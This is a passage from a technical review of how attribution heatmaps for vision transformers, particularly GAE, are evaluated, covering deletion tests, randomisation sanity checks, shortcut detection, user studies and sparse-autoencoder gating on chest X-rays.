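*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the test's most fatal flaws. In its experiments, which included a random map for comparison, the pattern of the removed pixels strongly affected how fast the score fell, apart from how informative the pixels were. For example, a map that scatters its brightest pixels over the whole picture may make the score fall faster than one that marks a compact region, and so be rated better without being more informative.

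One reply is to repeat the test with several replacements and trust only the results that hold for all of them. The top of Buratti and colleagues' table stays the same across replacements. But *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tried nine replacements on a vision transformer, with 6,000 explanations, and concluded that deletion depends too much on the choice of replacement to be reliable, though insertion was slightly more stable.

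Transformers can also process a shorter sequence, so Mehri and colleagues could drop the patches without replacing them. The model still receives an incomplete image, but one with no invented content.

A more thorough remedy is the remove-and-retrain test, in which the researcher deletes the patches ranked most relevant from every training picture and trains a new model on what is left. Because the new model has been trained on pictures with gaps, a fall in accuracy means that the deletion removed useful evidence. The test requires a full training run for every method and every level of removal. It also doesn't directly measure what the original model relied on, because the new model can learn to use evidence that the original did not use.

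A further problem with retraining is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a map outlines a bird perfectly, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained model can learn to recognise. A better map might therefore score worse. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem and proposes a test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), that reduces the leakage without retraining and cuts computation by up to 99%.

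In Rong and colleagues' experiments, ROAD made different versions of the test agree more often. But when the 2024 study of eight methods extended earlier attempts at consistent evaluation to more varied models and datasets, those attempts did no better than the ordinary tests.

### Evidence that works together

Cui and Fan illustrate their objection to deletion tests with a man and a woman who have a child. If either parent were removed, there would be no child, so a deletion test would give each of them all the credit.

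The same thing happens with a model that recognises a bicycle only by its two wheels. If the score drops from 5 to 0 when either wheel is missing, deleting the wheels separately credits each with 5, although the whole score is only 5. If one wheel is enough, deleting either wheel alone changes nothing, so both get a credit of 0.

A deletion curve avoids some of this because patches stay deleted, but it can still reward an incomplete map. If the model needs both wheels, a map that ranks one wheel first and the other last makes the model's score collapse as quickly as a map that ranks both first. If one wheel is enough, the same map does badly because the score stays high until the second wheel is deleted.

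Cui and Fan conclude that the test is inherently flawed, which seems too strong. The result of a deletion is still a fact about the model, and any explanation has to be consistent with it. The mistake is to treat the change in score as the contribution of one patch alone. Deleting many random combinations of patches, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with pieces of text, measures each patch's effect both with and without other patches present, but requires many more runs.

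### Masks and synthetic pictures

Jacovi and Goldberg reject mask tests because these tests assume that the model uses what a person would outline. Cui and Fan add that a mismatch has three possible causes: the heatmap is wrong, the model is poor, or the model has learned a pattern that people don't use. The score alone can't distinguish these causes.

A map can also score well without being accurate if the target is large. When the target is a box that fills 80% of the picture, a point chosen at random falls inside it 80% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and a close variant scored highest on most networks when the target was a box around the object. Tests with exact outlines showed that most of that advantage came from the use of boxes, not from accurate maps.

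Comparing maps with exact object outlines can still mislead if the score doesn't penalize pixels highlighted outside the object. In Buratti and colleagues' test on street and indoor scenes, Finer-CAM almost matched GradSkip in pixel accuracy (0.803 against 0.815). But Finer-CAM's maps spread over large parts of the picture, so its mean IoU was only 0.104, compared with 0.371 for GradSkip and 0.147 for transformer attribution.

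Tests on synthetic pictures rely less on human judgement. In FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds, each bird is built from parts, so the researcher can remove a beak or a wing without leaving a grey patch. The researcher also knows which parts distinguish the classes, but a model may not use all of them, so the researcher still has to remove parts and check how the output changes. A method that does well on simple drawings may do worse on photographs.

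### Tuning a method to its test

Cui and Fan think the field is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Researchers propose a method, adjust it until its deletion score beats those of other methods, and publish the score as evidence of faithfulness.

GradSkip shows how large the effect can be. Buratti and colleagues' choice of threshold for weak heads raised GradSkip's score by 0.08 in the mean-colour test, four times its lead over the next method. They tuned the other methods too, so the comparison isn't necessarily unfair, but a lead that small could be due to the settings as much as to the idea.

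The published form of GAE has no such settings, apart from the choice of output to explain. This puts it at a disadvantage against tuned methods, but its scores on new models are also less likely to come from settings chosen to raise them. A fairer comparison would tune every method on one set of pictures and models and report results on another.

### Randomising the model's weights

A model's weights contain everything it has learned, so an explanation should change if someone replaces them with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised all the weights at once, one layer after another, or a single layer while keeping the rest, and compared the resulting maps with the originals. A map that still outlines a cat after randomisation can't be showing what the model learned about cats, and may only be tracing edges in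 the picture.

Raw attention and rollout never use the final classifier, so randomising only the classifier's weights leaves their maps unchanged. GAE's gradients pass through the classifier, so its map should change. The size of the change is harder to predict. The attention weights stay the same, so a background patch with a very large weight may stay bright.

It is still unclear whether GAE passes the full check. The main text of Chefer and colleagues' 2021 paper doesn't report one. Beemelmanns and colleagues ran the check on their 3D detector, but only for maps made from the largest raw attention weights. Those maps passed, becoming meaningless when all the model's weights were randomised. When only the transformer was randomised and the trained image network was kept, the maps were very noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects.

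The closest evidence on gradients comes from *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026), which reports 168 randomisation checks on small medical-image classifiers. Gradient attention rollout gave mixed results. The classifiers have only two transformer layers and no CLS token, so the finding may not carry over to GAE on ViT-Base.

Passing the check would be weak evidence anyway. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to methods that give each input a score, calls the check necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues show in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (2023) that maps of random noise easily get high scores because they change completely every time.

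A failed check isn't conclusive either. The 2022 version of the same study cites a finding that Integrated Gradients fails when researchers discard the signs of its values and passes when they keep them. GAE discards negative values before it makes the map, so two maps could look alike even if their signed contributions were quite different. A check of GAE should therefore compare the signed products as well as the finished heatmaps.

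## What a reader can wrongly conclude from a map

A GAE heatmap gives each patch one number, so it can show where the model found evidence but not what the evidence was. If the patch on a fox's ear is bright, the model may have used the ear's shape, its colour, the texture of the fur or the contrast with the snow behind it.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) distinguish "where" a model looks from "what" it sees there. They think this difference explains why heatmaps failed to help people understand a classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. A heatmap can show that the model uses the ears, but not whether it looks for pointed or rounded ones. Across three datasets, heatmaps helped people less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. That is only a correlation, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also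 concludes that users may need information beyond the map.

Properties that cover the same area are especially hard to separate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a background texture and a colour cast, and recommends computing relevance in deeper layers, where different channels tend to respond to different concepts, then grouping pictures with similar patterns. With a single picture, a user can change one property at a time, such as by removing the colour, and run the model again.

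Audio has the same problem. Cui and Fan list detectors of faked audio among GAE's uses, with a variant that averages relevance over the output tokens. If each token is a short stretch of sound, a bright token shows when the detector found evidence of a fake, but not whether it responded to the voice, the background noise or traces of compression.

### Colour scales and smooth edges

Most software rescales each heatmap separately, so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. These two maps of three patches differ a hundredfold but look identical on screen:

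| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Map B | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| Either map after rescaling | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |

A user who asks for the "teapot" map of a dog photograph will therefore get a bright red patch somewhere, even if nothing in the picture meaningfully supports "teapot". Readers are likely to notice that patch first. *See What I Mean?* (2025), which models how people interpret heatmaps, starts its example with a reader drawn to the most prominent red region.

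Using the same colour limits for every map makes their colours comparable, but only for maps of the same model and the same kind of output, because GAE's values depend on the scale of the output. The values also don't add up to the class score, so a relevance of 0.10 can't be read as a tenth of a logit.

People may misjudge the strength of a heatmap even when its colours are meaningful. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with BagNet, a classifier that computes a heatmap for every class, sums each heatmap's values and predicts the class with the largest sum. Participants saw four of these heatmaps for a photograph of a bird and had to say which class the model had predicted, so they only needed to find the most strongly coloured map. They chose correctly 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

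The edges of a heatmap can mislead too. With ViT-Base, GAE produces a 14 by 14 grid of relevances, which the software enlarges to 224 by 224 pixels. If two neighbouring patches have relevances of 1.0 and 0.2, bilinear interpolation, a common way to enlarge a picture, changes the value evenly from the centre of one patch to the centre of the next, 16 pixels away. A contour at 0.5 then falls 10 pixels from the first centre, 2 pixels inside the second patch. Without smoothing, it would follow the border between the patches, 8 pixels from the first centre. The curve around a cat's ear in a published heatmap comes from this calculation, and the model may not have used the ear's outline.

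In medicine, the size of the patches can matter more than the smoothing. If a chest X-ray shows an area 35 centimetres wide, each of the map's 14 columns covers 2.5 centimetres. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the map has only 7 columns, each 5 centimetres wide, and can't show whether the model used a small nodule or the rib next to it. In the micro-ultrasound model that Cui and Fan mention, GAE scores whole regions of interest within a biopsy core, so the map shows no detail within a region.

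### Dark areas and missing features

GAE removes negative products, so a dark patch may have counted against the class. The model may also depend on something that has no clear place on the map or doesn't appear in the picture.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained convolutional networks to use shortcuts. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and in other cases added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other pictures made the network assign more than 85% of them to the matching class. When the researchers knew what to look for, the heatmaps they tested revealed the tag but were less effective for the blur. When they looked only at pictures without the shortcut, the maps did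 not conclusively distinguish the faulty networks from normal ones.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar failure in an animal classifier that had learned to rely on a small patch planted in its training pictures. The classifier made a mistake on a test picture that didn't contain the patch, so the Grad-CAM map for that picture could not show the patch. Tracing the prediction back to the training pictures revealed the cause.

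If a shortcut always appeared in the same place during training, a map can highlight that place even when the shortcut is missing. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a classifier on pictures with a planted marker. The classifier is 98.0% accurate when the marker is present and 63.0% accurate when it is missing. In 92% of pictures without the marker, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map still falls where the marker would have been, compared with 56% for a simpler gradient map. A bright patch on an empty corner isn't necessarily noise, because the classifier can use the marker's absence as evidence.

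Real shortcuts often appear in different places in different pictures, or in only a few pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) therefore divides pictures into meaningful segments and summarises the relevance in each segment across many pictures. This method found shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures, which a user who looks at ten maps could easily miss.

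### Overlapping maps for different classes

A patch that is bright on the "cat" map may be equally useful evidence for "dog". Suppose the CLS token gives a patch of fur an attention weight of 0.6, with a gradient of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The products are 0.30 and 0.24, so the patch can look bright on both maps. To first order, it favours "cat" over "dog" by only 0.06.

*GradToken* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) suggests another reason why maps overlap. The CLS token's query determines how much attention each patch receives, but training never ties that query to a particular class. The same query is used for every class, so its attention separates objects from background better than it separates one animal from another. A patch that receives almost no attention will therefore usually be dark in GAE's maps for every class.

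Their method, GradToken, replaces the shared query with a class-specific direction. It takes the gradient of the class logit y with respect to the CLS token's query Q in the last layer and compares it with each patch's key K:

Mⱼ = Kⱼ · ∂y/∂Q

GradToken does this separately for each head. It then adjusts the scores using the average attention map of the earlier layers, sets negative values to zero and averages the results across heads.

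If the query moves slightly in the direction that raises the "cat" logit most, the patches with the highest M gain the most in attention score. M therefore shows where the CLS token would attend to increase support for "cat". This may not be where it actually attended, so the formula doesn't measure what a patch contributed.

GradToken still scores better than GAE did in 2021 on the deletion test that Chefer and colleagues used for GAE. With the most relevant pixels removed first, where a lower area is better, GradToken's area for the predicted class was 15.97 and GAE's was 17.32. With the least relevant removed first, where a higher area is better, the areas were 58.37 and 54.61. On VOC, whose pictures often contain several kinds of object, GradToken's overlap with the object outlines was 46.02, compared with 44.31 for transformer attribution. No method in that comparison reached 50, so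 it is risky to treat the maps for two classes as separate lists of evidence.

### Sensible maps and wrong answers

A model can answer wrongly even when its map highlights the right object. For example, ChartGemma's map highlighted Shanghai, but the model answered Beijing. Several studies have tested whether people can use heatmaps to notice such errors. None used GAE, and most used Grad-CAM or older gradient methods on convolutional networks, so they are only indirect evidence about GAE.

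The most encouraging result comes from Colin and colleagues' experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied 15 pictures with the model's predictions, in three sessions of five. After each session, they predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures without seeing any heatmaps. The researchers divided participants' accuracy by that of people who had studied the same pictures without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped:

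| Heatmap shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Two kinds of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped people discover that the husky classifier relied on the background. By the last session, they predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. The kind of map accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's scores on huskies and wolves and about 4% on leaves. On foxes, where half the predictions shown were wrong, no method made a significant difference. Deletion scores didn't predict which methods would help people, so a method that scores well for faithfulness may still do little to help them.

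Kim and colleagues found that people often believed wrong predictions that came with a map. In one experiment, participants saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its Grad-CAM map. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. In another experiment, participants saw four possible predictions with their maps and had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model had been right, but only 26.4% when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each experiment had only 50 participants, and the researchers hid the class names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

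People who use a map to check a model's output can do worse than the model alone. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) reports this result for people who used heatmaps to check a dog-breed classifier.

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each assessed 80 chest X-rays. An AI suggested one finding per X-ray and was right 70% of the time. The participants saw its suggestion with a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, both or neither. Written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much, and adding the map reduced this overreliance. The combination was the most useful type of explanation.

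But Kayser and colleagues also found that clinically accurate explanations did harm when the AI was wrong. In one case, the AI incorrectly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and explanations that radiologists had rated highly misled participants into agreeing. On another X-ray, the AI was right, but poor explanations made participants less accurate than they would have been without them. The radiologists judged whether each explanation was medically correct, not whether it was faithful to the model.

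Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find unknown shortcuts. They asked 200 people to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, and told only half of them which shortcuts it might have learned. None of the explanations helped the uninformed half notice that the model relied on a shortcut. Even the informed half got no clear benefit from heatmaps made with SmoothGrad, though a method that tests for concepts named in advance did help them with visible shortcuts.

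*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. Colin and colleagues' result with huskies is a reason to take this seriously, since nobody told their participants about the background. But the husky model's shortcut was large, visible and present in many pictures, while most of the failures involve shortcuts that are smaller, harder to see or less common.

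The opposite mistake is to reject a model because its map looks strange. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight a planted tag even when the model doesn't rely on it.

### Chest X-rays and sparse autoencoders

Šula tried to make GAE's maps more faithful by adding information about what each patch contains. The thesis uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features. In the X-ray and endoscopy models, an autoencoder represents each patch's 768 numbers with 128 active features out of a possible 49,152. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, such as fur or printed text.

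For each patch, Šula multiplies the strength of every feature by its effect on the class logit and adds up the results. It converts this total into a gate, a number that multiplies the attention from other tokens to the patch in GAE's calculation. A patch with a typical total keeps its relevance. With a maximum gate of 10, patches with the highest totals can count up to ten times as much, and those with the lowest as little as a tenth as much.

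Šula tested the gates on 33,920 chest X-rays of people with COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy lungs, split into training, validation and test sets, and on two other collections. As a control, the thesis shuffles the links between the features and the vectors they represent. Higher is better for SaCo and faithfulness correlation, and lower is better for the deletion area:

| Test pictures | Method | SaCo | Faithfulness correlation | Deletion area |
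|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | GAE | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | With gates | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | Shuffled | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | GAE | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | With gates | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | Shuffled | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | GAE | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| | With gates | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | Shuffled | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The gates improved every score, although the change in deletion area for endoscopy was not statistically significant. Šula had used the same three measures to tune the gates on separate pictures, while GAE had no settings to tune.

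Šula concludes that the improvement depends on meaningful features, but the formula for the total suggests a simpler explanation. Let x be a patch's vector, g the gradient of the logit with respect to x, f the strengths of the features and D the matrix that turns features back into a vector. The total is then

Σₖ fₖ (Dᵀg)ₖ = g · (Df) ≈ g · x

The individual features disappear from the sum, which equals input times gradient for the whole patch, apart from the autoencoder's errors and a bias term. In the three layers used for the X-rays, the autoencoders reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the vectors, so the approximation should be fairly close. Shuffling changes D, so Df no longer resembles x. The control therefore shows that the gates require an accurate copy of the vector, but not that they require separate features. Computing the gates directly from g · x would test whether separate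 features are necessary, but the thesis doesn't include that comparison.

The individual features are still useful for examining the maps. One feature responded to watermarks and other printed text, and the gates usually made those patches darker. The gates change only the heatmap, so they would not stop the model from using the text as a shortcut, although Šula suggests that they probably do. If the model did use a watermark, the user would be less likely to notice. Some gates also darkened an animal's defining traits, such as a giant panda's fur or a vulture's feathers, which made the maps less faithful.

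Šula didn't test the maps with clinicians and leaves open whether the maps would help them notice faulty models. Other uses are even harder to judge. Cui and Fan list crop forecasting, time-series prediction and medical image retrieval, but don't report whether anyone checked the maps.

### Checking a map

Suppose a model classifies a chest X-ray as pneumonia with a logit of 4.0, and the map is bright on a hospital label in the corner and on part of the left lung. A user can first display the map as unsmoothed squares and note its highest value. They can then compare it with maps of other X-rays, using the same colour limits, to see whether the evidence is unusually weak.

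A reader can next compare this map with the one for "healthy". If the label is bright on both maps, it may not help the model choose between the two classes. A reader can examine that choice directly by mapping the difference between the two logits.

Displaying signed values can reveal areas that count against pneumonia. The simplest signed map adds up the signed products in the CLS rows of all layers. Its colours should be centred on zero, so that white always means no net effect. Signed maps can also mislead. When Cheng and colleagues used GradToken to explain a picture of a dog, 6 of the 12 heads gave the dog negative values, and a signed average did too.

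To find out whether the label mattered, the user can cover it and run the model again. If the logit falls from 4.0 to 1.5, while covering an equally large piece of plain background lowers it only to 3.9, the label probably mattered on this X-ray. Covering the bright part of the lung in the same way shows how much the model depends on that part. The user should repeat the test with different ways of filling the covered area.

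One X-ray can't show whether the model relies on the label in general. A better test is Adebayo and colleagues' measure of shortcuts, in which the user pastes the label onto many X-rays that the model classifies as healthy and counts how many switch to pneumonia. They advise making heatmaps from images that contain the suspected shortcut, and for the class associated with it.

A second explanation method is most informative if it works differently from GAE. Transformer attribution uses the same gradients and could make the same mistakes, whereas a method that covers parts of the picture and reruns the model needs no gradients. The user can then cover the regions where the two maps differ.
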